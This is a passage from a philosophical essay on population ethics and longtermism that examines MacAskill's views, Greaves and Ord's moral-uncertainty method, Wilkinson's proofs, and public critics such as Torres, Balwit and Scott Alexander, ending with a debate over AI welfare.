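According to Plant, MacAskill's practical compromise between theories is a critical-level view with a "low but positive critical level". The reasoning comes from Greaves and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (2017), which treats uncertainty about moral theories like uncertainty about facts. On this approach, we should multiply the value each theory gives an outcome by our confidence in that theory, and add up the results.

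If someone is 80 per cent confident in the total view and 20 per cent confident in a critical level of 10, a life at welfare $w$ has expected value

$$0.8w + 0.2(w - 10) = w - 2.$$

This is a critical-level view with a level of 2. It implies that no number of lives at welfare 1 can outweigh an excellent population. So MacAskill inclines towards the Repugnant Conclusion in theory, while his rule for making decisions rejects at least some versions of it. The difference is small, though, because enough lives at welfare 3 can still outweigh such a population.

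Other theories matter much less in this calculation when populations are large. Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that only people alive now matter, and 1 per cent confident in the total view. Everyone alive could give up 10 points of welfare to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen after their deaths. On both theories, this is a loss of 80 billion points. On the total view, there is also a gain of 400 trillion points, from 8 trillion future lives at 50 points each. Weighted by your 1 per cent confidence, that gain is 4 trillion, fifty times the loss. The sacrifice would be worth making even if you were only 0.03 per cent confident in the total view.

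Greaves and Ord say that in cases like this the total view, or another critical-level view, "overpowers" its rivals. They think it's at least very plausible that real future populations are large enough for this to happen. But the result also depends on how much difference we can make. If the sacrifice reduced the risk of extinction by only one percentage point, the expected gain would be 40 billion, and the sacrifice wouldn't be worth it.

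The method needs a common scale for different theories, and it isn't obvious that there is one. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller population is better by 25 points on the average view, and the larger one is better by 200 on the total view, so someone with equal confidence in both views should choose the larger. But we could just as well multiply all the average view's numbers by a million, and then they should choose the smaller. We can sometimes fix the scale by finding a judgment that both theories share. In the extinction example, an extra point of welfare for a living person is valuable on both theories, so we can count it as one unit on each.

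Many people will object that a theory shouldn't win just because it implies higher stakes. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see their result as a reason to reject the whole method. Bramble does reject it in this case, because he thinks the Heart is so unlikely that we should ignore it. That requires extraordinary confidence, since in the example above he would have to put the probability below about 1 in 5,000 on a question that divides philosophers who have spent decades on it.

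The alternatives have problems too. If we act on the theory we find most likely, and we are only 10 per cent confident in it, we might choose something we are 90 per cent sure is much worse. But the objection still has force, because the method gives enormous influence to any theory that places large enough values on outcomes, including one on which extra lives are a catastrophe. MacAskill himself counts it as a serious fault of the total view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a guaranteed utopia. It would be odd to object to that and still let a moral theory with a tiny chance of being true decide what we do. His confidence in the total view isn't tiny, so he doesn't need the extreme cases, but a reader who finds the view almost incredible has little reason to be persuaded by this argument.

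### How hard longtermism is to reject

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, argues against critics, including Setiya, Plant and Bramble, who think they can reject longtermism on moral grounds without looking closely at the facts. Wilkinson defines longtermism more strongly than MacAskill does, as the view that in at least some of our most important decisions, the best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. Wilkinson shows that denying this, even in principle, means giving up principles that most people accept.

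One of the proofs needs only five possible people. Ann is alive now, and the others would live in the far future.

| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better present | 80 | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| Better future | 20 | – | – | 80 | 80 |
| Rearranged | 80 | 80 | 20 | – | – |

"Better future" and "Rearranged" have the same welfare levels, two people at 80 and one at 20, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. "Rearranged" is better than "Better present" because it contains the same people, with Ben better off and nobody worse off. So "Better future" is better than "Better present". Each outcome has three people, so the proof doesn't depend on whether it's good to add people.

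A critic can reply that it does matter who has which life, because Ann exists whatever we do. Wilkinson has another proof that drops the principle this critic rejects and assumes only that we can compare any two outcomes with the same number of people. Someone who accepts Setiya's notion of parity might reject that assumption too, and say that outcomes with different people are often on a par. They would then have to explain why it's better for the couple to wait for the healthy child, since that is also a choice between different people.

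We can rarely be sure of improving the far future, so Wilkinson extends the argument to cases where the chance of success is only 1 in 1,000. The extension starts with a future that is certain to be great. We exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of a vastly better one, then a 99.8 per cent chance of one that is vastly better again, and continue for 999 steps. If each exchange is an improvement, the final gamble is better than the guaranteed great future, and therefore better than improving the present. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that at some point no gain, however large, is worth a tiny extra risk, which Wilkinson thinks is absurd. But refusing a further exchange starts to look sensible as the chances shrink, and this is the weakest part of the case.

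Wilkinson also considers futures that are both better and more populous. This requires the further principle that if a change is already an improvement, adding one person with an excellent life doesn't make the result worse than the starting point. Wilkinson notes that this principle doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion, even when combined with the others in the proof. This contradicts the claim that longtermism depends on the Repugnant Conclusion. A neutral range with no upper limit violates the principle, because the extra person can cancel the improvement.

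Wilkinson takes this to support reducing the risk of extinction, but the proofs don't show that. They compare a large future only with a larger and better one, not with no future at all, so someone who is neutral about whether humanity survives can accept every step.

Wilkinson's results also leave open whether we can influence the far future. Plant doubts that we can. He says that even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would have ended otherwise, which he considers a generous estimate, 300 years is very little on a scale of a million years. This is a serious objection to longtermism that doesn't depend on the Repugnant Conclusion.

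### What policy needs from population ethics

Some of the risks longtermists worry about could kill people who are alive today. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the risk of extinction in the next few years by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million of them in expectation. This matters whatever theory of population ethics one holds. Plant makes a similar point about the book's recommendations on pandemics and wars, and argues against MacAskill that if we already have good reasons to work on these problems, longtermism is hardly a moral revolution.

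But population ethics does affect how much we should spend on reducing the risk of extinction. In Setiya's example, cutting the risk by one in a million was worth 8 million lives. If we count only people already alive, it's worth 8,000, and saving a million people today would be better. Extinction is terrible under all of these theories, but the amount worth spending to make it less likely can differ a thousandfold between them.

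Budolfson and Spears (2022) are more optimistic about agreement. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, they argue that theories of population ethics differ in their policy implications much less than people assume. Their main example is climate change. On both the total and average views, governments should cut emissions faster than is politically feasible, so in practice they should cut them as fast as they can. Budolfson and Spears acknowledge that the two views can still differ on how much worse the other options are. That is a problem for applying their argument to longtermism, because whether the long-term future is a key priority depends on how much is at stake.

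They also point out that the average view, properly understood, averages over everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average of 10. If 8 trillion more live at 50, the average rises to about 49.5. So the average view can strongly favour survival as well. It doesn't support "Bigger Is Better", though, because another 8 trillion people at 50 would only raise the average to about 49.8.

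Budolfson and Spears then argue that the Repugnant Conclusion can't be a reason to prefer the average view, because that view also has repugnant implications once we include people whose lives we can't affect. Suppose 10 trillion such people have welfare 0. Adding 10 billion people at 100 raises the average to 0.1, while adding 10 trillion people at 1 raises it to 0.5. On the average view, adding the barely good lives is therefore better. Budolfson and Spears extend this result to critical-level views. But if the critical level is fixed at 5, adding a life at welfare 1 makes things worse no matter who else exists, so the result can only apply to lives slightly above 5.

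### MacAskill's view since 2022

MacAskill has since put more weight on trajectory change. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which we survive is about as high a priority as ensuring that we survive. He uses a simple model in which the expected value of the future is roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. Suppose we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but the future would then achieve only 10 per cent of its potential. The expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival to 100 per cent increases this to 10 per cent, while raising the quality of the future from 10 to 20 per cent increases it to 16 per cent.

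This makes his longtermism less vulnerable to Setiya's objection, because most forms of neutrality still allow us to prefer a better future to a worse one. But the disagreement remains. In the model, extinction has a value of zero and a good future has a positive value, and this still presupposes that a good future is better than none.

The saturation view of 2026 is a bigger change. It rejects both Parfit's original conclusion and the claim that doubling a civilisation always doubles its value. Under the toy model's formula, $x/(x+1)$, doubling $x$ from 0.01 to 0.02 almost doubles a cell's contribution, while doubling it from 100 to 200 adds only half a per cent. Forethought's draft suggests that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. As long as we are far below that, the theory behaves much like the total view, and extinction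 is still an enormous loss.

The theory also rejects several of the principles in Wilkinson's proofs, including the principle that it doesn't matter who has which life, because it gives weight to what kinds of lives there are. So a theory can fall outside those proofs and still support longtermism. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for designing the theory to fit his own intuitions. That is a reason to doubt the theory, but it doesn't make the theory inconsistent, and a consistent theory is enough to show that someone can be a longtermist without accepting Parfit's original conclusion.

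The new theory creates a different problem for longtermism. If the universe is infinite, other civilisations may already have produced every kind of good experience without limit. In the simplest version of the theory, nothing humanity did, including surviving, could then make the world better. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards a version in which each new good life still adds an infinitesimal amount of value, so survival would be better than extinction, but only infinitesimally.

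## How Torres and other public critics have used the passage

Émile Torres, who uses "they" pronouns, is an intellectual historian and one of longtermism's most prominent critics. They used to belong to the movement. In 2019 a colleague at a Cambridge research centre told them that effective altruism was "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but more or less agreed a few months later.

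Torres's two main essays against longtermism appeared in 2021, a year before MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, so neither can be a response to the book's discussion of the Repugnant Conclusion. In both, Torres attacks total utilitarianism, which combines the total view with the claim that we ought to do whatever has the best outcome.

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres cites a calculation by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. If $10^{14}$ people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives ($10^{14} \times 10^{-8}$). Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other makes it very slightly more likely that the $10^{14}$ will exist. Torres says that, by their own arithmetic, they would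 have to flip a coin. The example shows how demanding the total view is, but it doesn't involve the Repugnant Conclusion, since the future lives could all be excellent.

In the second essay, for the magazine Aeon, Torres compares a trillion people whose lives have a value of 1 with a billion people whose lives have a value of 999. The first world has the larger total value, so a utilitarian god would choose it. Torres adds that Toby Ord, MacAskill and Greaves had recently argued against taking this conclusion very seriously, and that for them the first world might really be better.

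Torres apparently means the statement by Zuber and colleagues, which all three signed. The signatories write that the conclusion "now receives too much focus", but they decline to endorse it and say they don't know whether the correct theory implies it. "Might really be better" is accurate, but it's equally true of anyone undecided. A year later MacAskill wrote that he inclined towards the conclusion, so Torres's guess about him was right, although the statement didn't show it.

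### Balwit's charge of selective quotation

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered both essays in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She accused Torres of taking quotations out of context. Torres replied in *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduces much of her post with comments in between.

Balwit's best example is a sentence by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the institute. Torres quotes him as making it "priority number one, two, three, and four" to reduce existential risk, meaning any risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for instance through extinction. But Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Balwit says he isn't even a consequentialist. She also objects to Torres's use of a line in which Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep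 for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom says that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

Torres answers that they are criticising the view Bostrom sets out, not Bostrom himself. That doesn't fit the Current Affairs essay, where Torres writes that Bostrom "declares" and "argues" these things and calls him the Father of Longtermism. Torres's better answer is that the phrase "unimaginably bad" has almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, while the idea of existential risk has a great deal. Someone can call two outcomes unimaginably bad and still give one so much more priority that the other never gets any money. Still, readers needed to see the sentence to judge that.

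Balwit is less convincing about Nick Beckstead. In his 2013 dissertation, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. Balwit complains that Torres relies on three sentences from a 198-page thesis. But in the Current Affairs essay Torres quotes the passage at some length, including "other things being equal" and Beckstead's remark that the two lives matter about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards. Torres also argues that the claim follows from the thesis's main argument, and if it does, its brevity hardly matters. Balwit replies that other things aren't equal, because donations go further in poor countries. Torres thinks a theory that needs this defense is already flawed.

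These disputed quotations don't concern the Repugnant Conclusion. Balwit's only reply to the Aeon essay's comparison of populations is that nobody will ever face such a choice and that every theory in population ethics has some equally strange implication. She adds that longtermists needn't be utilitarians, and that she isn't one. Torres quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as saying that the simplest argument for caring about the long-term future is a total utilitarian one. Carlsmith may be right, but there may also be other arguments for caring about it.

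### Are people containers for value?

Torres's main argument doesn't depend on any of these quotations. Torres says total utilitarians believe that people exist for the sake of value, rather than value for the sake of people, and treat us as "fungible containers of value". On that view, your death is bad only because the universe loses some welfare, and a new happy person could make up the loss.

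In one of Torres's examples, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years, and Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that time. Torres says that if both acts reduce the world's total welfare by the same amount, and only the total matters, we can't morally distinguish them, and anyone willing to torture Joey to stop him should be willing to torture Suzy too.

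Most people would agree that this is absurd, but the example is an objection to total utilitarianism, not to the total view. As philosophers use the term in population ethics, the total view only ranks outcomes. Someone can think that Joey and Suzy bring about equally bad outcomes and also think that Joey wrongs a million people, while Suzy wrongs nobody. Only someone who also believes that outcomes alone can make an act wrong, as total utilitarians do, has to treat the two acts as equally wrong.

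Torres uses a second example to criticize the ranking itself. In it, Jack is a person who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't. Setting aside the grief of the people left behind, the total view treats the death of Torres's best friend as no worse than Jack's never being born, if the same amount of happy life is lost in each case. Torres considers the friend's death incomparably worse.

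Richard Yetter Chappell, who also replied to Setiya, answered the general charge in *Value Receptacles* (2015). If you have to give up one of two twenty-dollar notes, he says, you don't care which, because you only want the purchasing power. But if you can save only one of two strangers, you should feel torn, even if you have equally strong reasons to save either. Each of them matters separately, and saving one doesn't cancel the loss of the other. Chappell argues that a utilitarian can accept all of this by caring about each person's welfare as a distinct goal, instead of caring about one sum to which people contribute. Balwit makes a simpler version of the point when she calls utilitarianism "humanistic", since welfare always has to be somebody's.

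I think Chappell's reply succeeds for people who exist. It works less well for Jack, because he doesn't exist and so we can't want his welfare for his sake. Torres insists that people who don't exist "cannot cry, bleed, be afraid", and that nobody does them a favour by creating them.

However, the same is true of a child whose life would contain nothing but pain. Nobody benefits when we decide not to have that child, yet the decision is clearly right. The natural explanation is that the child's suffering would be bad for the child. But then a happy child's joy would be good for that child, and Torres needs a reason to count the suffering but not the joy. They could say that the miserable child would have a complaint against us, while a happy child we never create has none. Many philosophers find this view attractive, but it doesn't help with MacAskill's couple, because the child with migraines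 has a life worth living, could not have existed without the migraines, and so has no complaint either. Torres says they are well aware of the problems with such views and offers to discuss them with Balwit.

The objection also does little to weaken MacAskill's proof of the Repugnant Conclusion. The step from World A to A+ harms nobody, and the step to World B takes 16 points from each of the people at 101 and gives 25 to each of the people at 60. Someone who thinks welfare matters for the sake of the people who have it has no obvious reason to object to either step. They could compare A with B directly and object that ten billion people lose 15 points each so that ten billion others can exist. But they would then have to deny that B is better than A whenever B is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, or say, as St. Jules does, that the value of A+ depends on whether B is available.

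### What Torres wrote after the book

In *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of thought about the subject, Torres defends the view that the badness of extinction depends entirely on how it comes about. They had already defended this view against Balwit, who asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth became sterile. Balwit thought the absence of future people would be a loss beyond the disappointment of would-be parents, and Torres disagreed.

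If that is right, the Repugnant Conclusion is a side issue. Torres would refuse to count enormous numbers of lives in favour of survival whether those lives were barely good or excellent. Torres's disagreement with MacAskill, like Setiya's, is therefore about neutrality.

In a May 2023 Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres cites MacAskill's book for the claim that bigger is better. They don't mention the Repugnant Conclusion or MacAskill's inclination to accept it, and they leave out his condition that future people be sufficiently well off. Without some such condition, the claim would be false even on the total view, since 16 trillion people at welfare level 20 have less total welfare than 8 trillion at level 50.

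The same year, Torres and the philosopher Rupert Read published an essay on *What We Owe the Future* that ends by comparing two worlds. In the first, 20 billion people live all at once, "trash everything" and party until the end. In the second, each generation has only a million people, but humanity lasts until 10 billion people have lived, which takes 300,000 years at thirty years per generation. Read and Torres say that longtermists would surely prefer the first world, other things being equal, and so don't really care about the future.

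The complaint is that the total view gives no weight to when people live, which the philosopher Johann Frick had pointed out in 2017. This differs from the Repugnant Conclusion because nobody's life has to be barely worth living. MacAskill's "Bigger Is Better" passage gives this reading of him some support, since it treats length and size as interchangeable. The first world also has twice as many people. If everyone's wellbeing is 50, its total is 1,000 billion, against 500 billion for the other.

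But much of the example's persuasiveness depends on its details. One reader suggested comparing 20 billion flourishing people spread over 100 centuries with 5 billion over 100,000, where it's much less obvious that the longer history is better. Longtermists also care about survival because a longer future would normally contain far more people, which the example rules out by stipulation.

This also raises a problem for Torres. Read and Torres call the second world more humane and more beautiful, and they value the succession of generations it preserves. If that succession is good in itself, and not for the sake of any particular person, cutting it short would be a loss even if nobody suffered. This is close to what Setiya says about continuing the human story, and it's hard to reconcile with the view that extinction is bad only because of how it happens. Torres could say that the first world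 is worse because of the damage its inhabitants do to each other and to the rest of nature, but then its short duration isn't what makes it worse.

### The Observer and Scott Alexander

The Observer's 2023 profile of Torres misstates both MacAskill's view and the Repugnant Conclusion. It reports that MacAskill rejects the conclusion, but MacAskill wrote that he inclines towards accepting it. This error makes his position seem easier to accept than it is. The profile also describes lives barely worth living as "misery", which makes the conclusion seem far worse than it is, because a life of misery has negative welfare and no number of such lives could outweigh anything good.

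The second mistake is easy to make. Zuber and colleagues note that philosophers' own standard examples of lives "barely worth living" may not be worth living at all, and that such lives might also not be much worse than ours.

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, reviewed the book in *Book Review* (2022). He presents MacAskill as wanting as many people as possible to exist. MacAskill doesn't hold that view, and it doesn't follow from the total view, which favours a larger population only when its total welfare is greater.

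Alexander's version of the argument uses the wrong numbers. He starts with five billion people at welfare 100, a total of 500 billion, and ends with a trillion people at 0.01, a total of only 10 billion. MacAskill's premises can't lead there, because every step has to raise the total. At welfare 0.01, the final population would have to exceed 50 trillion. The mistake doesn't undermine the argument, since the sequence can continue until it reaches that number, but a reader who checks the sums might wrongly conclude that the argument is a trick.

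Alexander refuses to accept the argument. He compares moral philosophers to a mugger who demands your wallet and then proves that, unless you hand it over, you must either approve of drowning kittens or give everything in the world to geese. If someone offered him a series of changes that each seemed an improvement but ended with seagulls pecking out his eyes, he would ask where the series led and turn down the first change, even though it looked good. In the same way, he would stay in the first world, with its five billion very happy people.

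Even Huemer grants that it can be rational to reject an argument, as Alexander does, without finding the flaw. Alexander has also explained that he doesn't picture the final lives as especially bad. He is repelled by the idea that people have to be sadder and poorer than they could have been, just to make room for more of them. So the usual reply, that he has mistaken a slightly good life for a bad one, doesn't apply.

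But foreseeing the end of the series gives Alexander a reason not to start it without showing that the first step makes things worse. If someone offered him only the first change and guaranteed that no others would follow, he would have no reason left to decline. He would have to agree that the first change is an improvement when it comes alone, and that its value depends on what comes next. This is a possible view, and again St. Jules holds it.

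Alexander's refusal to accept the Repugnant Conclusion works best as practical advice. He says that if every set of principles does something terrible when extended to infinity, he will stop extending them. Some signatories of the 2021 statement would sympathise, because they think a theory's consequences in realistic cases may matter more than its consequences in impossible ones. But longtermism is about a realistic case, since we can ask whether humanity's survival matters without imagining infinite populations. In the same review, Alexander sets out MacAskill's case for the future with some sympathy. He compares it to a wise adviser choosing to help India over Andorra because more people live there, and then discovering a country of 50 quadrillion. Public critics often treat the Repugnant Conclusion as something one must accept to take those future people seriously, but Alexander takes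 them seriously and still rejects it.

### Torres in 2026

Torres has more recently attacked MacAskill's conduct and the AI industry. In September 2026, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, they criticised him for his friendship with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur now in prison for fraud, and for a budget of up to $10 million to promote *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had encouraged Bankman-Fried to take a lucrative job and give much of the money away, which Torres sees as the ethics of someone who thinks only consequences matter. This criticism concerns how MacAskill thinks people should act, and it would be just as serious if he rejected the Repugnant Conclusion.

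In December, Torres wrote about utilitarians at AI companies in *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026). Torres says there are many of them, and fears that they will persuade policymakers to give AI models moral standing and that this will become an excuse for neglecting human needs. Torres cites a warning by a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that the company may be enslaving trillions of entities.

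The worry resembles the Repugnant Conclusion, with AI systems in place of the barely good lives. If 8 billion people each have a welfare of 50 and a trillion AI systems each have a welfare of 1, the AI systems have more than twice as much welfare in total. Once such systems exist, anyone who adds up the welfare of existing beings and counts all of it equally gets this result, even if they reject the total view and are neutral about creating new beings. The total view makes a difference earlier, when someone decides whether to create the trillion AI systems. People who aren't utilitarians can also worry about enslaving AI systems. Those who believe in rights usually object to slavery more strictly than utilitarians do, because they don't think a large enough benefit to others could justify it.
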